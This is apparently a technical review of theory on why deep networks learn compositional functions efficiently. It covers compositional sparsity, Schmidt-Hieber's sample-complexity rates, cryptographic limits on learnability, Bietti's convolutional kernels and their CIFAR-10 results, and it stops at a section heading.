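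In *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (February 2025), Poggio and Xu conceded that some earlier statements "may have been imprecise and thus potentially misleading". *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (October 2025), which lists GPT-5 alongside Poggio on its title page, focuses on numerical precision. Its construction rounds each input to b bits and requires the output to be within ε of the correct value. The network's size and depth are then polynomial in b + log2(1/ε). For inputs that b bits represent exactly, the target function f need not be smooth. For other inputs, if f has a slope of at most M, rounding adds an error of at most M × 2^(−b), which is about 0.01 when M = 10 and b = 10.

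But this version's bound is polynomial in the number of bits per input, with the number of inputs d held fixed, so it does not rule out the curse of dimensionality. Poggio fixes this in *A Perspective* (2026) by counting the bits of all the inputs together.

### How little the theorem rules out

A kernel method with a million training examples is also an efficient program, so every function it computes is compositionally sparse. Compositional sparsity alone therefore cannot explain why deep networks do better than kernel methods on some tasks.

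Poggio and Fraser treat "compositional sparsity" as equivalent to their older term, "hierarchical local compositionality". But the graph from the proof can look very different from the eight-input tree. A binary tree with 1,024 inputs has 10 levels. A machine that takes d² steps on d inputs unrolls into about a million levels when d = 1,024, far more than practical networks have. Both graphs are local, since each cell of the unrolled tape also depends only on its neighbours, and by the same rule everywhere. The intermediate values on the tape need not correspond to anything like the parts of an object. Poggio's slides describe the graphs as having constant or logarithmic depth, which the proof does not establish. Constant depth is impossible for a function that depends on all of its inputs, because L levels of two-input nodes reach at most 2^L inputs.

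This matters when other results rely on the theorem for their scope. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco, Poggio and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on approximation and on test error for functions with general sparse graphs. They call the results broadly applicable because every efficiently computable function has such a graph. But a graph with a million levels also fits the definition, and its bound may be too large to be useful.

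"Polynomial" is also meaningful only for a family of tasks with a growing number of inputs. Poggio and Fraser acknowledge this, giving the example of detecting a car in ever larger images. For photographs of one fixed size, the theorem does not give a number of units.

Poggio and Fraser also claim the converse, that a computable function with a sparse graph is efficiently computable. This holds only if a program can construct the graph efficiently, a condition known as uniformity. Suppose f returns one bit that depends only on the number of inputs, d. For each d, this bit is a constant that a single node can represent, but a program may need exponential time to compute it. Poggio's October 2025 paper mentions uniformity but treats it as inessential to its main message.

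### Cryptographic functions

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem also covers functions that no feasible method can learn from examples. Danhofer and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time method can learn every circuit of a certain polynomial size from examples of inputs and outputs, whatever form the method's predictions take.

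The functions behind this result are themselves compositions. Each is built from a secret key, say of 128 bits, and a generator that stretches one key into two new ones that look random. The first input bit selects one of the two. The generator then stretches the selected key, the second input bit selects again, and so on through all d inputs. Each step is quick to compute, so a deep network of moderate size can represent the function. But without the secret key, no feasible method can predict the outputs for new inputs noticeably better than guessing.

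If we keep one output bit, there are at most 2^128 candidate functions, one for each key. By the same calculation as for the 64-input tree, a learner with unlimited time can reach 90% accuracy from 1,000 random examples. The difficulty is finding a key that fits those examples. The computability theorem therefore guarantees that a small network exists for every practical task, but not that anyone can find it from examples.

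### Known graphs and intermediate steps

Danhofer and colleagues reply that practical tasks need not be as hard as the worst case. They list several types of sparse function that efficient methods can learn, and argue that a learner often has more information than inputs and outputs alone.

The architecture can help by fixing part of the graph before training starts. A convolutional network, for example, connects each unit only to a patch of its input. Poggio and Fraser conjecture that gradient descent can solve the training problem if the graph is known. This can't hold in general, because in the cryptographic example the graph and every gate can be public, with only the key secret. Poggio is more careful in his March 2023 memo, where he expects success "in many cases (but certainly not always)".

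In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the designer does not fix the graph. The attention layers combine information from different positions in a text, with weights that depend on the text itself. Poggio and Fraser conjecture that these layers learn to pick out the few words that matter. To complete "The red apple fell from the", for instance, the network would rely mainly on "apple", "fell" and "from". Poggio and Fraser leave open how well transformers can recover the graph when the training data do not include the intermediate results.

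Learning is much easier when the data include the intermediate steps. A two-input gate is a table with four entries, so a few examples of its inputs and outputs determine it. Danhofer and colleagues conclude that a learner can learn any efficiently computable function if it has a separate training set for each constituent function. They relate this to a 2023 theorem by Eran Malach about models that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The theorem states that for every efficiently computable function, there is a dataset from which even a linear model of this kind can learn it. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that language models benefit in the same way when they write out their reasoning step by step. But someone or something has to produce the intermediate steps for the training data, and a photograph labeled "dog" doesn't include any.

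Poggio and Fraser leave optimisation as an open problem. They do not know which graphs a learner can discover from data, how much intermediate supervision it needs, or whether gradient descent can find the constituent functions without further constraints. A function also has many sparse graphs, and they ask which one a network learns.

In January 2026, Poggio went further and listed as a theorem the claim that if a function is efficiently computable, each of its constituent functions is learnable, and so the whole function is learnable in practice. This conclusion depends on data that include the inputs and outputs of the constituents, and the examples in the cryptographic case do not include them.

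The 2026 paper also predicts that engineers should be able to remove most of the weights in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and leave only a few per unit with little loss of accuracy. Poggio calls this prediction falsifiable. Such pruning would be useful, but the computability theorem does not imply that it will work. A unit that adds up 1,000 weighted inputs is equivalent to a tree of 999 two-input additions with a scaling step for each input. A fully connected network is therefore already compositionally sparse, and a failure to prune it would not refute the theorem.

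## Schmidt-Hieber's theorem: how many samples an ideal learner needs

Poggio and Mhaskar's theorem guarantees that about 70 units, ignoring constants, can represent the eight-input tree to within 0.1. It does not cover how much data a learner needs to set their weights. Schmidt-Hieber's *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (*Annals of Statistics*, 2020) answers this question for a learner with unlimited computing time.

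### The rate

The learner estimates f from P examples. Each example consists of a random input x and a noisy measurement y = f(x) + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and f, averaged over new inputs, so an error of 0.01 means the estimate is typically off by 0.1.

If we know only that f has r derivatives, the best possible error falls as P^(−2r/(2r+d)), where the 2r in the denominator comes from noise. Without noise, the error would fall as P^(−2r/d), the square of the rate for smooth functions given earlier.

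Now suppose that f is a composition with several levels, and that each constituent function on level i has at most s_i inputs. Schmidt-Hieber proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the error falls as the slowest of the rates

P^(−2r_i/(2r_i + s_i)),

where r_i is the effective smoothness of level i. For the binary tree with two derivatives everywhere, the effective smoothness is 2 and the rate is P^(−2/3). For a generic function of eight inputs with two derivatives it is P^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 therefore takes about 1,000 examples for the tree and 1,000,000 for the generic function. With 32 inputs the generic function takes 10^18, while the exponent for the tree stays the same.

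Dividing the top and bottom of the exponent by r gives 2/(2 + s/r), so the rate depends only on s/r, the effective dimension that Poggio and colleagues use to count units. The last step in f1(x1) + … + fd(xd) has d inputs, but addition is infinitely differentiable, so it doesn't slow the rate. The sum can be learned at the rate P^(−2r/(2r+1)), the same as a single function of one variable.

The inputs to a constituent function need not be neighbours, and the learner does not have to know which inputs they are. If f can be written as a composition in several ways, the fastest of the resulting rates applies.

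However, 1,000 is not a practical estimate. The proven bound includes a factor of about (log P)³, which is 330 at P = 1,000. Even if every other constant were 1, the bound for the tree would fall below 0.01 only at nearly a billion examples. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithms are probably an artifact of the proof. He did not try to keep the other constants small, and they can grow with d. He notes that deep learning outperforms other methods only on large samples, which would fit a fast rate with large constants.

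### Rough functions at later levels

A level's effective smoothness can be lower than the number of derivatives its own functions have. This happens when a later function doesn't have the bounded slope that Poggio and Mhaskar's proof requires. For example, the square root turns an error of 0.01 near zero into one of 0.1.

Schmidt-Hieber allows such functions by letting r be a fraction. A function of smoothness 1/2, such as the square root, can turn an input error of δ into an output error of about √δ. The effective smoothness of a level is its own smoothness multiplied by that of every later level, with later values above 1 counted as 1. A later function with a limited slope therefore leaves the effective smoothness of earlier levels unchanged, while one with smoothness 1/2 halves it.

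For example, suppose the functions in the first level have four inputs and smoothness 2, and those in the second have one input and smoothness 1/2. Taken separately, each level has a rate of P^(−1/2). But the second level reduces the effective smoothness of the first from 2 to 1, so the rate for the whole function is P^(−1/3). Reaching an error of 0.01 then takes 1,000,000 examples instead of 10,000.

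### Approximation error against the size of the class

Suppose the learner considers every network of a given shape with at most W nonzero weights, all between −1 and 1, and picks the one with the smallest squared error on the training examples, a method called least squares. The chosen network's error on new inputs has two sources.

The first is approximation error, since even the best network in the class differs from f. For a constituent function with s inputs and r derivatives, the squared approximation error is about W^(−2r/s). Schmidt-Hieber, like Poggio and Mhaskar, measures this error by its maximum over all inputs, so the errors at each level can be combined into a bound for the whole composition.

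The second source is noise, which can make a wrong network fit the examples best. It adds an error of about W/P, for much the same reason that 1,800 examples were enough for the 64-input tree. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Rounding the weights to a fine grid leaves finitely many networks, and the logarithm of their number is roughly proportional to W, even counting every choice of which weights are nonzero. A learner that doesn't know the shape of the tree therefore needs only a logarithmic factor more examples, though it can need far more computing time.

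A larger W reduces the first error and increases the second. They are equal at W = P^(s/(2r+s)), which gives the rate in the theorem. For one node of the tree, with r = s = 2 and P = 1,000, W is 10 and each error is 0.01. For the generic function of eight inputs, reaching the same errors takes 10,000 weights and 1,000,000 examples. The weight counts match Poggio and Mhaskar's unit counts, with about 100 examples per weight. Counting all seven nodes of the tree would raise its total from 1,000 examples to 7,000.

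Schmidt-Hieber's networks use ReLUs. For ReLU networks, Poggio and colleagues had only a bound based on the function's limited slope. To benefit from higher derivatives as well, Schmidt-Hieber builds curves out of zigzags. The function x(1 − x) is the sum of a tent of height 1/4, a zigzag with two teeth of height 1/16, one with four teeth of height 1/64, and so on. At x = 1/4, the first contributes 1/8, the second 1/16 and the rest nothing, which gives the exact value, 3/16. Each additional zigzag requires one more layer with a few units, and m zigzags reduce the error to below 2^(−m). The network can then compute products and join polynomials that each approximate f in a small region.

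Because of this construction, the required depth grows with log P. For the eight-input tree at P = 1,000, the published condition required about 90 layers. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023), in a *Correction* to the paper, replaced it with one that requires about 60 and left the rate unchanged. Both depths are far greater than the function's three levels.

### The matching lower bound

No other method can beat this rate on all functions in the class by more than logarithmic factors. Schmidt-Hieber proves this using functions that differ by bumps too small to distinguish reliably from the noise. Suppose a constituent function has two inputs and two derivatives, and its domain is divided into 10 cells. Ignoring constants, the limit on the derivatives allows a bump of height 0.1 in each cell. With 1,000 examples there are about 100 per cell, and averaging 100 measurements still leaves an uncertainty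 of 1/√100 = 0.1. The learner can't reliably tell which cells contain a bump, so its squared error is about 0.01. A function of eight inputs has 10,000 cells of the same width, so the learner would need 1,000,000 examples to have 100 per cell.

The lower bound also limits how small a network can be. If networks with far fewer than ε^(−d/r) weights could approximate every function with r derivatives to within ε, least squares over those networks would converge faster than the lower bound allows. This argument requires weights between −1 and 1 and loses factors for depth and for log(1/ε), but unlike DeVore, Howard and Micchelli's theorem, it doesn't require the weights to depend continuously on f.

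### Wavelets and Gaussian processes

Some standard methods, such as wavelet estimators, cannot reach the compositional rate. A wavelet estimator writes f as a weighted sum of fixed, localised waves and estimates each weight from the data. Schmidt-Hieber compared this approach with least squares over his networks on functions of the form h(x1 + … + xd), where h has smoothness r of at most 1. Least squares achieves the rate P^(−2r/(2r+1)), while wavelet estimators do no better than P^(−2r/(2r+d)). With r = 1 and d = 8, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 examples with the networks and at least 10^10 with wavelets.

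The function h(x1 + … + xd) can form diagonal stripes across the whole domain, which a wavelet estimator has to represent separately in every small cube. Each coefficient adds an error of about 1/P, and even an ideal choice of which coefficients to keep doesn't help. However, one hidden layer is enough for this function because it depends on a single projection of the inputs, so the comparison is evidence for adapting the features to the data but not for depth.

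Gaussian process regression is a Bayesian kernel method. It treats f as a random function, uses a kernel to specify how strongly its values at two inputs vary together, and updates on the examples. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, studied functions of the form h(g1(x1) + … + gd(xd)), where h and every g have limited slope. The best possible squared error falls as P^(−2/3), up to logarithms. For any Gaussian process with mean zero, whatever its kernel, they proved that it falls no faster than

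P^(−(2+d)/(2+2d)).

Their proof uses narrow pyramids, one in each of m small cubes. A network can compute any one pyramid with 2d + 1 ReLUs in two layers. A Gaussian process fixes in advance how strongly it shrinks each component of the estimate towards zero. To fit whichever pyramid is present, it must therefore leave all m components nearly unshrunk, and each one adds noise of about 1/P.

The resulting gap is modest. For d = 8 the bound is P^(−5/9), so an error of 0.01 takes at least about 4,000 examples instead of 1,000. As d grows, the minimum implied by the bound never rises above 10,000. This is too weak to establish a curse of dimensionality for Gaussian processes in general, and Giordano and colleagues leave that question open. They do prove one for Gaussian processes built from wavelets, whose error falls no faster than P^(−2/(2+d)). For d = 8, an error of 0.01 then again takes at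 least 10^10 examples.

The general bound holds for every kernel chosen without looking at the data, including kernels built from patches. It does not cover methods that learn features and then apply a Gaussian process to them, or deep Gaussian processes, which feed the output of one random function into another. According to Giordano and colleagues, *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* showed in 2021 that deep Gaussian processes reach the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. Methods other than neural networks can therefore exploit composition.

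*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) reports an exponential gap for the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide network in the lazy regime. The inputs are points on a circle, so a large number of input variables cannot be the cause of the gap.

### The minimisation nobody can carry out

Schmidt-Hieber's guarantee applies only if the learner's training error is close to the smallest that any network in the class can achieve. Let Δ be the average gap between the two. If Δ is larger than the theorem's error bound, the error on new inputs is within constant factors of Δ, so a learner that gets stuck with a large Δ loses the fast rate.

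Nobody has an efficient method that finds the minimum in general. There are about 10^180 ways to choose which 70 of 10,000 possible weights are nonzero, before setting any of their values. The cryptographic functions discussed earlier also suggest that no method will be efficient on every composition.

Solving the least-squares problem is a bigger obstacle than sparsity. *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality* (Bauer and Kohler, 2019) had already shown that least squares over multilayer networks can avoid the curse for functions with suitable structure. *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression estimates* (Kohler and Langer, 2019) obtained similar results without requiring sparse networks, which removes the search over positions. But the learner still has to solve the least-squares problem, which *Estimation of a regression function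 from dependent data* (2026) describes as "prohibitively expensive" for deep networks in practice.

*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that wide networks trained by gradient descent can match the best rates of kernel methods. The proof shows that the network stays close to a kernel method, so it gives no reason to expect the faster compositional rate.

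Discussants of Schmidt-Hieber's paper objected that practical networks don't need an explicit sparsity limit, because gradient descent already tends toward simple solutions. Schmidt-Hieber conjectured in reply that this tendency is not enough when the data are noisy. He expects that the estimate from a network that fits every noisy measurement exactly may not converge to f, even with unlimited data.

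### Networks with more weights than examples

The W/P term is useless once the network has more nonzero weights than there are examples, as large modern networks do. Huang and colleagues replace the number of weights with a measure of their size, which takes the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer, with a small adjustment for the constants, and multiplies the results across layers. If this product is at most K, the error from noise is about K/√P, however wide the network is. A larger K allows a better approximation but increases the error from noise, and balancing the two errors gives a rate for compositional functions. They describe this as the first such guarantee for networks of unlimited width.

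The drawback is a much slower rate. For a binary tree whose constituent functions have two derivatives, their formula gives P^(−1/(4 log2 d + 2)), which is P^(−1/14) for eight inputs. The table compares the bounds for d = 8 and r = 2, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Function | Squared error | Examples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, sparse networks | Binary tree | P^(−2/3) | 10^3 |
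| Least squares, sparse networks | Generic | P^(−1/3) | 10^6 |
| Least squares, limited norm | Binary tree | P^(−1/14) | 10^28 |
| Least squares, limited norm | Generic | P^(−2/49) | 10^49 |

In the norm-based theory, the tree is far easier to learn than the generic function. But the norm-based bound for the tree is better than the classical bound for a function with no compositional structure only when the tree has at least 128 inputs.

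These are upper bounds, so very wide networks may need fewer than 10^28 examples. Huang and colleagues say that neither their approximation bound nor their noise bound is known to be sharp. One likely source of looseness is the noise term, which falls as 1/√P instead of 1/P. Sharper methods exist for very wide shallow networks, but extending them to deep ones remains largely open.

Their learner must also find the network within the norm limit that has the smallest training error, and the paper gives no efficient way to do so. In practice, engineers often train without an explicit limit until the network fits every example. Huang and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee extends to these networks.

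## Bietti's convolutional kernels: what patches, pooling and a second layer add

Schmidt-Hieber's ideal learner has to solve a minimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. No efficient learner for compositional functions was known, so it was unclear whether convolutional networks learn them in practice. In *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models*, Bietti (2021) therefore turned to kernel methods, which have efficient learning algorithms.

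The learner is kernel ridge regression, which chooses the function f that minimises the average squared error on the P training examples plus a penalty λ‖f‖². The norm ‖f‖ depends on the kernel and measures how complex f is under that kernel. Finding the best f means solving P linear equations for its P coefficients, so training cannot get stuck in a bad solution. The slow step is computing the kernel for every pair of examples, which took about 10 hours on 1,000 processor cores for 50,000 small photographs.

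### Fully connected kernels gain nothing from depth

A year earlier, kernels had seemed unable to explain any benefit of depth. In *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, Bietti and Bach (2020) studied the kernels of very wide fully connected networks. If all inputs have length 1, such a kernel depends only on the cosine of the angle between two inputs. When training changes only the last layer, one hidden layer of ReLUs gives a function κ of this cosine, and each further layer applies κ again.

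What matters is how κ behaves when the two inputs nearly coincide. For a cosine of 1 − t, with t small,

κ(1 − t) ≈ 1 − t + 0.3 t^(3/2).

The fractional power 3/2 determines how smooth a function has to be for the kernel to represent it. Applying κ twice gives about 1 − t + 0.6 t^(3/2). The coefficient has doubled, but the power is still 3/2, and further layers don't change it. The deep kernel therefore represents essentially the same functions as the shallow one, with norms that differ by at most a constant factor. The one exception is that a shallow kernel whose units have no constant term leaves out some functions because of symmetry, which a small modification fixes. The result also holds when training changes every layer, with the power 1/2 instead of 3/2.

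Experiments supported this. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the kernel's accuracy was 98.60% with one hidden layer and between 98.65% and 98.67% with two to four. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) extended the theorem to many other units with a corner or a similar kink. Polynomial units are an exception. If each unit squares its input, one hidden layer gives polynomials of degree 2, two give degree 4 and three give degree 8.

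Bietti and Bach noted that depth might still help other architectures, such as convolutional ones. The 2021 paper shows that it does.

### Building a convolutional kernel

The construction comes from *Convolutional Kernel Networks* (Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues, 2014). For an image that is a strip of N positions, x_u is the patch at position u, for example three neighbouring pixels.

The first step is to extract all N patches. The second is to map each patch x_u to a long list of nonlinear features, φ(x_u). Nobody has to write this list down, because the kernel uses only the inner product of two such lists, which is a simple function k(x_u, x′_w) of the two patches. In most of Bietti's experiments, for patches of length 1 at an angle θ, this was

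k = exp((cos θ − 1)/0.36),

which is 1 for identical patches and about 0.06 for perpendicular ones. The third step is pooling, here with a weighted average over nearby positions. The kernel K(x, x′) for two whole images is then the inner product of their pooled features.

Without pooling, this is

K(x, x′) = k(x_1, x′_1) + … + k(x_N, x′_N),

so each patch counts only against the patch at the same position in the other image. If an object moves by five pixels, the two pictures may appear unrelated. With global pooling, which averages over the whole strip, K is the sum of k(x_u, x′_w) over all pairs of positions, divided by N, and moving the object makes no difference. Bietti's pooling is in between, with weights that follow a bell curve.

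To add a layer, treat the pooled features at a few adjacent positions as a new patch, apply another nonlinear kernel, and pool again.

In 2014, computing such kernels exactly was infeasible even for about 10,000 images, so Mairal and colleagues approximated theirs with a small network that learned its filters from unlabeled image patches. The network classified 82.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Bietti computed such kernels exactly on the same dataset.

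### From single patches to pairs

With one layer, the functions that the kernel can represent are sums of functions of single patches:

f(x) = g_1(x_1) + … + g_N(x_N).

This is the sum of local terms from the start of the report, which leaves out interactions between patches.

A second layer changes this if its kernel is nonlinear. The simplest choice is to square the inner product. For a second-layer patch that covers two positions, without pooling, this gives

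(k(x_1, x′_1) + k(x_2, x′_2))² = k(x_1, x′_1)² + 2 k(x_1, x′_1) k(x_2, x′_2) + k(x_2, x′_2)².

The middle term is a product of two patch kernels, so it can represent functions of both patches together, such as an eye detector multiplied by a mouth detector. The two-layer kernel therefore represents sums of functions g_uw(x_u, x_w) of pairs of patches. Pooling and the size of the second-layer patch limit how far apart the two patches can be.

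Cubing the inner product gives groups of three patches, and the fourth power gives groups of four. An exponential kernel in the second layer includes all of these. A three-layer kernel that squares twice also gives groups of four, but arranges each group as a pair of pairs.

So depth can matter even for a method that never learns new features, if the layers are local. In a fully connected kernel, the first layer takes in the whole image, so there are no separate patches for a second layer to combine. The functions built by the convolutional kernel are still more restricted than Poggio and Mhaskar's trees, because its second layer multiplies patch features in a fixed way, while a constituent function in a tree can be any smooth function of its inputs.

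### Absolute and relative position

Pooling affects which of these functions have a small norm. In the one-layer sum, each position u has its own function g_u. The norm penalises changes in g_u from one position to the next, and wider pooling strengthens this penalty.

For example, suppose pooling gives each position a weight of 1/2 and its two neighbours 1/4 each. If g_u is the same everywhere, pooling leaves it unchanged and the norm does not increase. If g_u rises and falls along the strip with a period of four positions, pooling halves the variation, so the weights on the pooled features must be twice as large, which doubles the norm. If g_u changes sign at every step, pooling cancels it and the kernel cannot represent the function.

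With two layers, pooling after the first layer penalises quick changes in g_uw when either patch moves, so f cannot depend too sharply on the exact distance between them. Pooling after the second layer penalises quick changes in g_uw when both patches move together, so f cannot depend too much on where the pair is in the image. Because the second pooling is usually wider, distance can matter more than location. This suits a face, where the mouth has to be at roughly the right distance below the eyes but the face can be anywhere in the image.

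*Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (Misiakiewicz and Mei, 2021) calculates how much patches and pooling each reduce the number of examples a one-layer kernel needs. The inputs are d independent values of −1 or 1. The target is a polynomial of degree q in which each product involves inputs from a single patch of size s, and shifting the whole input leaves the target unchanged. The table ignores constants, and its last column is for d = 30, s = 10 and q = 3.

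| Kernel | Examples needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^q | 27,000 |
| Fully connected, global pooling | d^(q−1) | 900 |
| Patches, no pooling | d s^(q−1) | 3,000 |
| Patches, pooling over 5 positions | d s^(q−1)/5 | 600 |
| Patches, global pooling | s^(q−1) | 100 |

Global pooling saves a factor of d regardless of the degree, while patches save a factor of (d/s)^(q−1), which grows exponentially with the degree. This fits Poggio and colleagues' view that the exponential advantage comes from locality.

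A simulation with these values of d, s and q matched the predictions. Misiakiewicz and Mei then gave alternating signs to the terms of the target, so that it was no longer the same at every position. Kernels with global pooling failed completely on the new target, those with local pooling did worse than before, and those without pooling did as well as before.

### Error bounds for two layers

For two-layer kernels, Bietti used a general bound for ridge regression. If the kernel can represent the target f*, and the noise has variance 1, the squared error is at most a constant times

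‖f*‖ √(K̄/P),

where K̄ is the average of K(x, x) over the inputs. A good architecture makes both ‖f*‖ and K̄ small. The target in the example applies the same function g to every pair of patches:

f*(x) = sum of g(x_u, x_w) over all positions u and w.

The table gives the published bounds for a signal with N positions, in units of ‖g‖/√P. The last column sets N = 10.

| Pooling after layer 1 | Pooling after layer 2 | Positions in a second-layer patch | Bound | N = 10 |
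|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | N | N^2.5 | 316 |
| None | Global | N | N² | 100 |
| Global | Global | N | N | 10 |
| Global | None or global | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With ten positions, the best design has an error bound about 316 times lower than the worst. Because the bound falls as 1/√P, the worst design needs about 100,000 (316²) times as many examples for the same guarantee. For N positions, the gain in the number of examples is up to N^5. Bietti's paper describes the gain in sample complexity as "a factor up to" N^2.5, which is the gain in the error bound. For one-layer kernels, it does count examples, giving a factor of N where the bound improves by √N.

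The table also overstates the differences between designs. After global pooling in the first layer, every position holds the same average. A second-layer patch with ten positions then contains ten copies of that average, so its kernel is 10² = 100 times the kernel for a patch with one position. Multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't change ridge regression's predictions if λ is multiplied by the same constant. The two designs with global pooling in the first layer therefore make the same predictions once λ is adjusted, and the apparent gain from the smaller patch disappears.

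The designs without pooling in the first layer have a similar redundancy. Their second-layer patches cover the whole strip, so each pair of input patches occurs N times, and the published norm uses only one of these copies. Spreading g equally over all N copies lowers the norm from N‖g‖ to √N‖g‖. The bounds then become N² without any pooling and N^1.5 with pooling only after the second layer. For N = 10, the corrected gain is still large, a factor of 100 in the bound and 10,000 in the number of examples, and all of it comes from pooling.

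The gain is this large because of two assumptions, the first being that different patches are almost uncorrelated. The proof assumes that the average product of the two patch kernels is at most a small number ε unless both compare a patch with itself, and the table sets ε to zero. In the best design, K̄ is at most 1/N + εN. A 32 × 32 photograph has 1,024 positions, so ε must be below about one in a million for the second term to be smaller. With the exponential kernel, even independent patches give an ε of about 0.06. Subtracting a constant from the kernel removes most of this when patches are independent and have many pixels, but neighbouring patches in a photograph are not independent, because they overlap and look alike.

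The other assumption is that the target f* applies the same g to every pair of patches, so it doesn't depend on where a pair is or how far apart its patches are. Rearranging the patches at random would leave f* unchanged. Global pooling after the first layer suits this target because it discards all information about position. For the same reason, it could not distinguish a face from a jumble of facial features.

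Patches also weaken the smoothness requirement without removing it. For kernels such as the ReLU one, a function of s numbers typically needs more than (s − 1)/2 derivatives for the kernel to represent it. That is 13 for a 3 × 3 colour patch, which has 27 numbers, and more than 1,500 for a whole 32 × 32 colour image. For one-layer kernels with independent patches, Bietti also proved a faster rate. If the function applied to each patch has r derivatives, the squared error falls as

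P^(−2r/(2r + s − 1)).

This rate is close to Schmidt-Hieber's for a single constituent function with s inputs, and here an efficient method achieves it. But the result covers only sums over single patches. Pooling makes the corresponding two-layer analysis harder, and Bietti left it open.

### Results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Bietti used an exponential kernel on 3 × 3 patches in the first layer and varied the second layer. The table gives the test accuracy for two second-layer patch sizes.

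| Second-layer kernel | 3 × 3 patches | 5 × 5 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80.9% | not reported |
| Degree 2 | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Degree 3 | 87.7% | 88.2% |
| Degree 4 | not reported | 88.3% |
| Exponential | 87.9% | 88.3% |

A linear second layer adds no interactions between patches, so this kernel is similar to a one-layer kernel. Making the second layer exponential raises accuracy by 7 points. A second layer of degree 2 gives 6 of those points, so most of the benefit comes from pairs of patches. Groups of three add a little under one point, and larger groups add almost nothing.

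Using larger patches in a one-layer kernel recovers only a small part of the gain from adding a second layer. Bietti trained one-layer kernels with 6 × 6 patches on 10,000 images to test whether two layers help simply by combining information from a larger area. The best of these kernels reached 75.8%, compared with about 74% for 3 × 3 patches and 79.4% for two layers with degree 2. A nonlinear second layer also helped on SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, where an approximate version of the kernel reached 78.5% with a linear second layer, 88.6% with degree 2 and 89.5% with an exponential one.

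The experiments also show that classifying photographs is unlike learning the target in the two-layer bounds. Shrinking the second-layer patch to a single position did no harm for that target, but it lowered the accuracy on 10,000 images from 80.1% with 5 × 5 patches to 76.3%. Pooling in these kernels is local, so a single position covers only patches that are close together. Classifying photographs evidently requires interactions over longer distances.

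Without pooling, the accuracy on 10,000 images fell below 40%, whereas similar kernels with pooling reached about 80%. This drop probably exaggerates the effect of pooling, because the kernel without pooling still skipped positions between layers and so also lost information. The type of pooling clearly matters, since replacing the bell-curve weights with equal ones reduced the accuracy of the best two-layer kernel from 88.3% to 75.9%, which is lower than the result with a linear second layer. Preprocessing also had a large effect. Bietti removed correlations between pixels within each patch before computing the kernel, and doing this for the whole image instead lowered the accuracy from 88.3% to about 80%.

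### More layers and learned features

These experiments provide little evidence for hierarchies with many levels. A three-layer kernel with exponential kernels in every layer reached 88.2%, no better than the best two-layer kernel. Myrtle10, a ten-layer kernel that Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues published in 2020, also reached 88.2%. Bietti also compared different ways of forming groups of four patches, using 10,000 training images. Squaring in both the second and third layers gave 80.5%, and a single fourth power in the second layer gave 80.2%. Bietti suggests that the deeper arrangement may model the interactions better, but a difference of about 30 test images is too small to show this.

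Misiakiewicz and Mei concluded from these results that depth may matter less for convolutional kernels than for convolutional networks. Favero and co-workers later developed the theory for kernels with more layers, showing that their spectra divide into one sector per hidden layer.

The kernels also provide little evidence about learned features. Bietti trained an ordinary ReLU network with the same two-layer architecture, and it reached at best about 83% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for the kernel, so training the features did not help in this shallow design. Shankar and colleagues used deeper architectures, and their trained networks were more accurate than the corresponding kernels. Bietti tentatively suggests that depth has additional advantages when a network can adapt its features to the data.

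When the accuracies above were published, in 2021 and 2022, the best convolutional kernel reached about 90% on CIFAR-10 and the best convolutional networks 99%. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, raised the record for a fixed kernel to 91.2%, partly by adding altered copies of the training images to make the dataset 20 times larger. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, reached 94.5% with a method that has no network weights but adjusts the similarities between images at every layer during training. ResNets, a standard type of deep convolutional network, reach about 95%. The kernel methods also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison is not a clean test, but it suggests that much of the remaining gap is due to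 learning features, which kernel methods can also do.

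## Very wide convolutional networks: efficient on local tasks, not on global ones

Bietti's error bounds apply only to functions with a finite norm under the kernel. We can compare learners more generally by the exponent β in error ~ P^(−β), where P is the number of training examples. A larger β means test error falls faster as P grows. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, cite measurements on ImageNet with β between 0.3 and 0.5, so halving the error takes roughly 4 to 10 times as many images. Under the curse of dimensionality, β would be about 1/d, where d is the input dimension, which is close to zero for a photograph.

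To find out which properties of a network raise β, they used a teacher-student set-up. The target is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process with one kernel, the teacher, and a second kernel, the student, learns it from P noiseless examples. Researchers can then measure how β changes when the student has larger patches than the teacher or no weight sharing. The target functions have an infinite norm under the teacher kernel, so Bietti's bounds do not apply to them.

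The 2021 paper studies local targets, which are sums of functions of single patches. An image's label would be such a target if it depended only on which small features the image contains, not on their arrangement. Two years later, the same group studied targets in which distant inputs interact and found that these do suffer from the curse of dimensionality.

### Sums of functions of patches

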